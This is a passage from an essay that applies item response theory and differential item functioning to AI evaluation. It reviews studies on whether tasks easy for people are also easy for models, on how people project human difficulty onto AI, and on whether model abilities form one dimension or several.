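An item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A lower average score in one group does not establish DIF, since that group may be less able. A maths problem about baseball shows DIF if students who have never seen the game get it wrong more often than students who have seen it and are equally good at maths.

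An item can show DIF without being faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items in English and maths. Many of the words linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test designers included on purpose. An item about such a topic can be harder for one group because its members know less about the topic, which is a real difference in what they can do. Similarly, if counting boxes is harder for models than for people of the same overall ability, the item may be fair and the models may really be weak at counting.

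To find DIF, testers must compare equally able members of the two groups. They match them using anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult for both groups. When both groups are students, most of the test can serve as the anchor while testers examine a few suspect items, but it is unclear which items could serve for people and models. In the invented table, a tester who used the coding item as the anchor would put the average model 4 units above the average person, while one who used the counting item would put it 4 units below. So the question of whether a model is as able as a person may have no answer until someone picks the anchors, and that choice can determine the answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem because it compares models only with each other.

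### How closely the two difficulties agree

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models rarely differ as much on real items as on the invented ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured how well the two agree on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international school test in maths and science. They gave the problems to adults recruited online, collecting about 40 answers per problem on average, and defined a problem's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then put each problem once to ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5.

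ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including the easiest. How hard a problem was for people explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, so the second premise was false for that model on that test.

These results are from August 2023 and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so they are weak evidence about current models. Dreyfuss and Raux present them as a symptom of a deeper mismatch, not as a general estimate. Well before language models, researchers had observed that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

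Newer studies mostly find some agreement between what people and models find difficult, though how much depends on the material. In *HUME* (2025), the rank correlation between people's and language models' performance was 0.52 across 19 combinations of text-processing task and language, and 0.47 for GPT-5 alone. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.) In *RIDE* (2025), which used 2,000 competition maths questions and 35 models, the correlation between the human difficulty rating and the models' accuracy was −0.52, negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises. This figure uses the models' average accuracy at each difficulty level, which hides the variation between questions at the same level.

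Other material shows little or no agreement between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares IRT difficulty estimates, based on models' answers, with several human-based measures of difficulty. Most datasets showed very little or no positive correlation. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, some correlations were negative. This may be partly because measures such as an expert's rating of "easy", "medium" or "hard" are only rough guides to how often people fail.

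That can't be the whole explanation, because human and model difficulty also agree inconsistently when researchers use real test results. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares the probability that models gave to the correct option with the share of students who chose it. Correlations were highest on a reading test, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Some fourth-grade history items produced negative correlations. Model size had no clear effect, so there is little evidence here that models come to find the same items hard as people do simply by getting larger.

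The exceptions are often more informative than the correlations. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports results for 23 models on tasks that behavioural economists pay people to do. The models did well at addition, which economists consider demanding, but badly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which takes people less thought. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggled more than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers were numerical or had no Wikipedia entry.

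*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a different pattern in French trivia. The models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones, so the human difficulty levels predicted model accuracy to some extent. Five French speakers then answered questions on the topics where the models had done best and worst. On the worst topics, the people did gradually less well as the questions got harder, while the models stayed close to chance even on beginner questions, which are easy only for someone who knows a little about the topic.

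Models can also solve problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares models' answers to Dutch word puzzles with three human judgments per puzzle. Models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people solved, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers found no single reason for this.

Models can make the opposite mistake to the sceptic's when they rate how difficult items are for people. According to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of items in a reading and writing test. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings agree more with each other but are no closer to students' results.

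These results don't establish whether agreement between human and model difficulty has grown since 2023, because the studies used different items and difficulty measures. The question also gets harder to answer as models approach perfect scores, because few failures remain for human difficulty to predict.

A correlation of 0.5 makes difficulty for people a useful but imperfect guide to difficulty for models. If both kinds of difficulty follow bell curves, models reverse the human order for about one pair of items in three. Knowing only that an item is easy for people should therefore leave some uncertainty about how hard it is for a model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its difficulty for models is −2 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Without lapses, the strong model then fails it 3.3% of the time and the weak one 19.5%, so a failure favours "weak" by 5.9 to 1, compared with 17.8 to 1 if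 the difficulty were certain to be −2. A failure is also evidence about the item, because if the model that failed is strong, there is an 82% chance that the item was one of the hard ones.

### Human projection

Whether or not human difficulty is a good guide to models, people rely on it. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and their account of it has two parts. The first is reasoning of the kind that IRT formalises. People think of an AI as having a certain level of ability, and they treat successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones as the most revealing. The second is the difficulty that they put into this reasoning:

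$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is a task's difficulty for people, $\delta^{A}$ is its difficulty for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$ is a person's estimate of its difficulty for the AI. The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 for someone who judges the AI's difficulties correctly to 1 for someone who uses the human difficulties instead. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that a person takes human difficulty as a first guess and then gets a noisy hint about the AI's. The noisier the hint, the larger λ should be, so on this account projection is a sensible response to having little information.

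To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux paid online participants for accurate predictions about the same maths problems. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done, and another of 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Neither group heard about the other. Each participant first tried to solve ten problems, then gave a percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right.

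On average, participants gave the person a 64% chance of success and ChatGPT 80%. For every 10 points of human difficulty, their estimates fell by 6.7 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's real success rate hardly changed with difficulty, so participants overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they gave it around a 90% chance, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they gave it around 65%. Among participants judging a person, the estimates of the most optimistic tenth fell by only 3.5 points, so a high opinion of ChatGPT's maths could explain most of the difference between the two slopes. ChatGPT's smaller slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants thought human difficulty mattered only half as much for ChatGPT.

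The next stage was closer to the sceptic's situation. Participants estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT would solve one hard problem. They then saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, either among the easiest for people or among the hardest, and could revise their estimate. They lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

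The slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux fitted imply that an easy failure lowered participants' assessment of ChatGPT by only about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure did, while a hard success raised it by about 13 points more than an easy success did. One explanation they suggest is that easy and hard failures differ less in what they reveal about ability than easy and hard successes do. Lapses would produce this pattern.

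### All or nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about where to use an AI. Suppose an AI does better than people at tasks they find hard and worse at tasks they find easy. The best policy is to use it only for the hard tasks. But someone who projects fully and follows this policy will see the AI do better than people on the hard tasks, infer that it has more ability, and expect it to do better on the easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person can settle only on using the AI for everything or for nothing.

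They tested this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants handed 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw each result. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the researchers called the AI a black box and described its behaviour in the passive voice to avoid making it seem human.

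With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI both the easy and the hard problems, which was a mistake because people were better than the AI at the easy ones. With the black box, 15% did so, and the share who made the best choice was 73%, compared with 55% with Morgan.

These figures come from a small second sample, with groups of 59 and 58 people, so the difference in over-adoption amounts to about eleven participants. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade school level and the other at high school level. That was a reasonable change, but it makes the finding about the best choice less secure than the one about over-adoption, which they had planned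 to test and which held in both samples.

The mistake here was to trust the AI too much. A sceptic who dismisses a cyber result because of the car wash failure and an enthusiast who gives Morgan the easy problems both assume that tasks are as hard or easy for a model as they are for people. The sceptic reasons from a failure and the enthusiast from a success.

### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also looked for projection outside maths, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked. When it goes wrong, it typically gives sound advice on a different question. Some of these mistakes look natural to people and others look bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but a distracted human might have given it. An answer about brands of baby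 food is just as unhelpful and much stranger.

The researchers found five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, parents had rated the two answers as about equally useless but one mistake as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. Half the parents saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones.

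Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after unreasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. When the parents could choose between links to the chatbot and to a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it. This last comparison is much weaker evidence than the others because it rests on about 6 people against 15.

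This experiment was about how closely a wrong answer resembled a right one, not how easy the question was. It may still be a better match for the car wash story, because much of that story's appeal comes from the strangeness of the answer. Dewey's strange mistakes came from a matching procedure with its own measure of similarity, and most of its answers were very useful, so the parents had less reason to stop trusting it than they would have had with a human adviser.

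Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so human performance is a natural place to start. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid some mistakes but learn more slowly. Which approach works better depends on how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for models. The correlations range from roughly zero to 0.5, so the better approach will differ from one field to another.

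### From one subject to another

The maths experiments asked people to generalise from one maths problem to another, but the sceptic generalises much further, from a car wash to a computer network. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people are willing to generalise. They showed participants how an unnamed language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would answer another. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

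For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Where they did, wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model trained on the judgments predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour makes little difference to what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to lower their expectations, which is how the sceptic reasons. But if people usually keep unrelated subjects apart, many who laughed at the car wash answer may never have drawn any conclusion about hacking.

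Vafa and colleagues also found a possible harm to users. They compared eight models by how well people's expectations, as predicted by the trained model, matched what the models could do. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but last when mistakes were heavily penalized, because its successes led people to expect too much. However, scores under the heavy penalty ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now obsolete.

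People may be more willing to generalise about an AI than about another person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths, and to estimate their own scores and those of a partner. The partner was either another person or a language model chosen to perform about equally well. Participants who got no feedback estimated that an AI partner answered 3.0 more questions out of 12 correctly than they did, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner.

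Kelly and colleagues then fitted IRT models to these beliefs instead of to test results. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted better than one with a single ability, so participants did allow for strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after repeated feedback, although the true correlations were similar for people and AI. People therefore seem to assume the third premise, that one ability governs easy and hard tasks alike, more readily about machines than about other people.

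Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked such beliefs from one task to the next. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in varying orders. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for trip planning and 90% for picture questions. Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

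Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because they think people should start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. A single number accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores, so someone who doesn't know how a system's abilities relate to each other can reasonably expect a system that does well at one task to do somewhat better than average at another. Carrying over 30 or 40% of a difference might be too much or too little, depending on the tasks. In this experiment, doing so was misleading only because the researchers had set the three accuracies independently.

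Within each task, participants changed their minds about half as much as they should have. The researchers calculated the right amount for each participant by applying Bayes' rule to the participant's own statements about how a right or wrong answer would affect their beliefs. When people see results one at a time, they may react too little to a single failure rather than too much.

### An experiment that found no extra penalty

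In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones, but the results did not support it.

Their 577 participants, a broad sample of American adults, watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven with a fork or some other complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

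More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It made little difference whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones. Before rounding, the difference was about 1 cent, with a standard error of 1 cent, so it could easily have been due to chance. No difference emerged when there were several errors instead of one, either.

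Two other results suggested projection. Errors on simple diagrams lowered participants' general opinion of how useful AI is more than errors on complex ones did, as measured by a questionnaire before and after. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams also bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. This second result came from an unplanned exploratory analysis, but it would make sense if people who know little about AI rely more on human difficulty, as Dreyfuss and Raux's formula predicts.

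### Reconciling the results

The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, a difference worth about 2.6 cents when the reward is 50 cents. In the diagram experiment, bids changed little in response to errors in general. A tool that fails half the time is worth 20 cents less per attempt than one that fails a tenth of the time, but bids fell by only 6 cents. If bids were equally insensitive to the kind of error, the expected difference would shrink from 2.6 cents to a little under 1 cent. The experiment found a difference of about 1 cent, and it was designed to detect differences of around 5 cents. Anthis and colleagues' results therefore count strongly against a large extra penalty for easy errors, but they are compatible with one of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux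 found.

Participants may also have learned something that the average bid doesn't show. They bid on a mix of simple and complex diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple ones could sensibly bid less for those and more for the complex ones, which would barely change the average. Dreyfuss and Raux asked only about hard problems after showing a single result, so their participants had no such pattern to learn from.

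Anthis and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They distinguish alignment, meaning how well an AI's pattern of errors fits what a user already expects, from clarity, meaning how sure the user is of what the tool can do. People rely on a calculator for arithmetic, for example, and don't expect it to hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, both patterns were about equally easy to spot, since the errors always fell at one end of a visible scale. On this view, people tolerate strange failures that they can predict, and failures with no visible pattern would hurt most. Anthis and colleagues propose testing this by tying errors to a feature that users are unlikely to notice.

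Clarity can't explain everything, because a third of the participants who worked with Morgan still chose badly after 60 problems with immediate feedback. Morgan's human-like presentation may explain the difference. A tool that draws diagrams has little in common with a person, so users may not have thought to judge it by human standards, just as participants who saw the black box were less inclined to. The diagrams also varied less in difficulty than the maths problems. Most adults could draw either kind of diagram, whereas most people who tried the hardest maths problems couldn't solve them.

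The car wash answer should encourage projection because it came from chatbots that talk like people, the mistake was bizarre by human standards, and most viewers had not seen enough other results to notice a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that it would lower expectations more than an ordinary mistake. But in the experiments, an easy failure lowered expectations by a few percentage points within a single subject, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that it would often have no effect on expectations in a distant subject. Someone who rejects the Zero Energy result outright because of the car wash answer is reacting far more strongly than the typical participant in any of these experiments.

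## Several abilities instead of one

The sceptic's third premise is that one ability governs both the easy task and the hard one. Anyone who expects an AI's abilities to rise and fall together assumes this. The worked example was also built on it, because a single number, θ, set each candidate's chances on every item. Testing the premise requires a model in which a test-taker can be good at one thing and bad at another.

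Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) does this by giving each test-taker several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Each item has a loading for each ability, *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, which sets how much that ability counts on the item. Mathematicians call such lists of numbers vectors. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the usual formula, which in the notation used so far is

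$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a\,(k_1\theta_1 + k_2\theta_2 + \dots + k_D\theta_D - b)\big)$$

where *D* is the number of abilities, and *a* and *b* are the item's discrimination and difficulty. Suppose that θ₁ is perception and θ₂ is technical skill. Counting boxes in a photograph might have loadings of 1 and 0, so that only perception matters, and finding a bug might have loadings of 0 and 1. An item that asks which machine in a network diagram is easiest to attack might have 0.5 and 0.5.

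### When a strength can offset a weakness

Because the formula adds the abilities together, a test-taker who is weak in one can make up for it with another. Psychometricians call such a model compensatory. In a non-compensatory model, an item needs every ability at once, and the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Take three candidates for the network diagram item, with every difficulty set at 1 and a discrimination of 1.

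| Perception, technical skill | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 62% | 39% |
| 0, 3 | 62% | 24% |
| −3, 6 | 62% | 2% |

All three candidates have the same total ability, so the compensatory model gives them the same chance of success. In the non-compensatory model, the more uneven a candidate's abilities are, the worse it does. The second candidate's chance of success could never exceed 27%, its chance on the perceptual part, however much its technical skill improved.

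The sceptic's fifth premise, that a weakness will also spoil harder work, relies on hard tasks being non-compensatory. Real attacks on computer networks are probably compensatory in some parts and non-compensatory in others. An agent that reads screenshots badly can often get the same information from a text command. But if it can't work out how a piece of software handles passwords, it may have no other way in.

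Using the wrong form can distort the results. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) builds on earlier findings that fitting a compensatory model to non-compensatory data substantially underestimates the higher skills. For example, if a technically strong candidate fails diagram items because of poor perception, the fitted model could account for some of those failures with a lower estimate of technical skill. This error would understate the strongest skills of test-takers whose abilities are uneven.

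The answers don't always show which form is right. *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* reports only small differences between the two forms on individual items and none in total scores, and concludes that its data couldn't distinguish them.

### A failed puzzle and a technical success

Now suppose each candidate is either strong (3) or weak (0) at perception, and either strong or weak at technical work, with half the candidates strong at each. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0, knowing a candidate's level on one doesn't help us predict their level on the other. At 0.5, 75% of candidates are at the same level on both, and at 0.9, 95% are.

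A candidate fails a purely perceptual puzzle of difficulty −2, then passes a purely technical item of difficulty 2. The table gives the odds that it is strong or weak at *technical* work.

| Correlation | After the failed puzzle | After the technical success too | Both, with 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 6.1 to 1 for "strong" | 6.1 to 1 for "strong" |
| 0.5 | 2.6 to 1 for "weak" | 2.3 to 1 for "strong" | 3.7 to 1 for "strong" |
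| 0.9 | 9.2 to 1 for "weak" | 1.5 to 1 for "weak" | 2.4 to 1 for "strong" |
| 1 (a single ability) | 17.8 to 1 for "weak" | 2.9 to 1 for "weak" | 2.1 to 1 for "strong" |

The calculation of the 2.6 starts with the failure, which makes it 94.7% likely that the candidate is weak at perception. Three-quarters of candidates who are weak at perception are also weak at technical work, compared with a quarter of those who are strong at perception. The chance that this candidate is weak at technical work is therefore 0.947 × 0.75 + 0.053 × 0.25, or 72%.

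With no correlation, the sceptic's inference fails completely. At 0.5, one success on a hard technical item outweighs the failed puzzle. At 0.9, it falls just short unless candidates sometimes lapse. The correlation hardly matters when there is a larger amount of direct evidence. If the candidate gets seven of ten hard technical items right, as in the earlier example, the odds favour "strong" by about 1,000 to 1, even with a correlation of 0.9 and no lapses.

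Even if a hundred failed puzzles made it certain that the candidate was weak at perception, the odds that it was weak at technical work would never exceed 3 to 1 if the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, or 19 to 1 at 0.9. These limits arise because each ability has only two levels here, and an extreme weakness on a continuous scale could imply more. GPT-6 Astra has also failed at counting repeatedly, so what those failures imply about its hacking depends heavily on how strongly such abilities are correlated.

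### One large dimension

AI models' abilities are fairly closely correlated, at least those that popular benchmarks measure. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to all the benchmarks together. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. In the data behind the ECI, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it and none dominates, so it looks like general capability. Epoch AI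 filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar cases, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

In other analyses, one dimension accounts for an even larger share. Krumdick and colleagues found almost 70% in their data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks and gives 40–60% as the usual figure for human cognitive tests.

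The differences between these figures don't mean much, because the share depends on which benchmarks and models are in the table. Five written tests of knowledge, maths and code are less likely to show a second dimension than dozens of tests that include video and computer use. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, part of the general dimension comes from what people choose to test.

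### Progress makes everything correlate

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. The correlation disappears if we compare only ten-year-olds. Similarly, two abilities can correlate across AI models from different years because newer models tend to be better at both.

Suppose that perception and technical skill are unrelated among models of the same generation, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 within a generation. A second generation, with the same number of models, averages 4 points higher on both. When we pool the two generations, the correlation between perception and technical skill is 0.8, even though perception doesn't help us predict a model's technical skill once we know its generation.

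One of Epoch AI's benchmarks measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and it covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another benchmark, which tests reading of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests.

Researchers can correct for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. When Krakauer did so, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied the same correction to 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. The largest dimension's estimated share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that the data are compatible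 with no drop at all. One dimension remained dominant in both studies.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant dimension in an older collection of results is largely a proxy for model size. Human testing has no obvious equivalent to model size, which is one reason to be careful about applying its methods to AI models.

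These corrections may go too far. Zhu points out that newer models are better, so removing the effect of date also removes real progress. But the corrected figures are the relevant ones for the sceptic's inference. We already know that GPT-6 Astra came out in 2026, so we need to know whether models that are better at perception than others *of the same age* are also better at technical work.

The corrected correlations are around 0.7. Krakauer's average is 0.71, and two of the three pairs of dimensions in Zhu's corrected scores have correlations of 0.67 and 0.72. If abilities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.7 becomes about 0.5 when we sort models into "strong" and "weak", so the 0.5 row of the table is the most realistic. Even 0.5 may be too high for the sceptic's purposes, because neither study tested perception. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had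 scores on it.

### What a single dimension misses

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis suggests that perception and technical work are less closely related. Four benchmarks in which agents carry out tasks, such as office work or operating a computer, have large positive weights, while a video benchmark, a visual puzzle test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath have negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" in the analysis's title.

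The second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it describes how models with the same general capability differ. Among these models, the better agents tended to be worse at vision tasks, which is close to the combination that sceptics find implausible. However, the component was only borderline distinguishable from noise, and all the models are now old.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at where the ECI's single number predicted scores badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that companies optimise their models for different things. For the same reason, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI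 value despite being very capable in its own field.

Zhu tested how much the extra dimensions matter in practice by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three dimensions explained 81%. This small advantage was statistically clear with the best-performing kind of prediction method but disappeared with another kind. The standard statistical test for the number of dimensions had found only one. Zhu concludes that the two tests measure different things, since a dimension can be too weak for the standard test to detect and still improve predictions a little.

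All these results compare models only with other models, which limits their bearing on the sceptic's case. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that models that count better than other models also tend to hack better than other models. It would not mean that a model that counts badly by human standards also hacks badly by human standards, because every current model could count worse than a child and write code better than most professionals without changing the correlation. A counting question that all models fail also can't be used to predict which of them are good at anything else. The data would have to include people to support the connection the sceptic makes between counting and hacking.

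### People and models on four axes

A model published in September 2026 extends the ECI to four abilities and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models. A single scale could not fit both people and AI models, because their ranking depends on the kind of test. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while for many AI models it is the other way round.

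The model is compensatory and has a guessing floor for each benchmark. Its makers named the four axes after looking at which benchmarks had the purest loadings on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below expert groups |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research maths | Above every human group |
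| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests, mostly near saturation | Unknown, as nobody ran these tests on recent models |

If these results are right, the third premise is false when we judge models by human standards. The same model can outperform every group of experts on one axis and do worse than them on another. For example, the best model scored 94.6% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, while experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%.

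The makers say the result on the science axis probably reflects how widely the models can recall facts across a field more than any ability to do research. They also find that every AI model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis. A chatbot from 2023 was not a better scientist than a committee of experts, so the axis can't be measuring scientific ability in the ordinary sense.

The puzzle result may already be out of date. The makers finished their analysis at the end of August 2026 and predicted that AI would catch up with experts on this axis in 2027. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the same series. The November counting results suggest that the puzzle result still holds, but the model did not include them.

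A bigger problem is how little data there is. Only 6% of the grid of test-takers and benchmarks contains a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure settled on two different sets of axes. The makers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts on *every* ability, and that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last. All the runs agreed on the axes only when both assumptions were included.

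The first assumption, that experts can't be worse than anyone less qualified, matters for the finding about puzzles. Researchers mostly give easy tests to ordinary people and hard tests to experts, so there are few direct measurements of how experts do on tests that are easy for people. The experts' position on the puzzle axis must therefore depend partly on this assumption, which is plausible for abstract puzzles but is not a result.

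Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and both solutions fit the scores equally well. Positions on the science axis barely changed, but in those four runs the best AI models were still below average adults on puzzles and about to overtake every human group on agentic work. The finding that AI models are above people in science is therefore fairly secure, but the comparison on agentic work, the axis closest to hacking, remains uncertain. The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did, which suggests that the four axes capture real structure in the scores.

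### Predicting new answers

Prediction is a good test of whether extra abilities are more than a convenient description. Krumdick and colleagues built a dataset for this test, called WILD, in which 65 AI models answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a multidimensional ability model to the answers from 55 of the AI models. They then used it to choose a few questions for each of the other ten, and predicted from the answers how those ten would do on 112 tasks they had not yet tried.

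The predictions were within 7 percentage points of the true score on average after only 16 questions, and within 6 after 128. The multidimensional model included one general ability that applied to every question. It did about as well as ordinary IRT with one ability when given 16 questions, and better on every task when given 128. One ability is therefore a good first guess about an unfamiliar model, and the others become useful as the model answers more questions.

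WILD consists mostly of short questions with clear answers, and its main analysis leaves out reasoning models. A small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested that the method works for them too. But Krumdick and colleagues warn that long tasks with many steps and tools may need abilities that WILD doesn't cover, and breaking into a network is such a task.

Other researchers use many more abilities and decide in advance which ones each question requires. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models and predicted which new questions each model would get right. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.89, where AUC is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. IRT with one ability scored 0.5, the same as random guessing, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers gave every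 new question the same default difficulty. IRT with one ability therefore had to make the same prediction for all of a model's new questions, which always gives an AUC of 0.5.

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *SkillEval*, which covers 3,811 models and 100 named skills. On questions whose difficulty could be estimated from other models' answers, ordinary IRT with one ability had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the 100 skills. Knowing how hard each question is for models helped prediction more than knowing each model's skills in detail. Ordinary IRT can't predict answers to questions that no model has tried, but the 100 skills had an AUC of 0.72 for those questions.

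A language model's general standing seems to carry over from one subject to another better than its particular mistakes do. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, trained a multidimensional ability model on one set of questions, such as maths, and tested it on another, such as facts from Wikipedia. The ability model predicted well within a set. Across sets, it could sometimes still predict which language models would do better on a given question, but its predictions of which questions a given language model would get wrong were often not much better than chance. A wrong answer to a question about a car wash is therefore probably weak evidence about a language model's ability in network security.

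### Axes without fixed meanings

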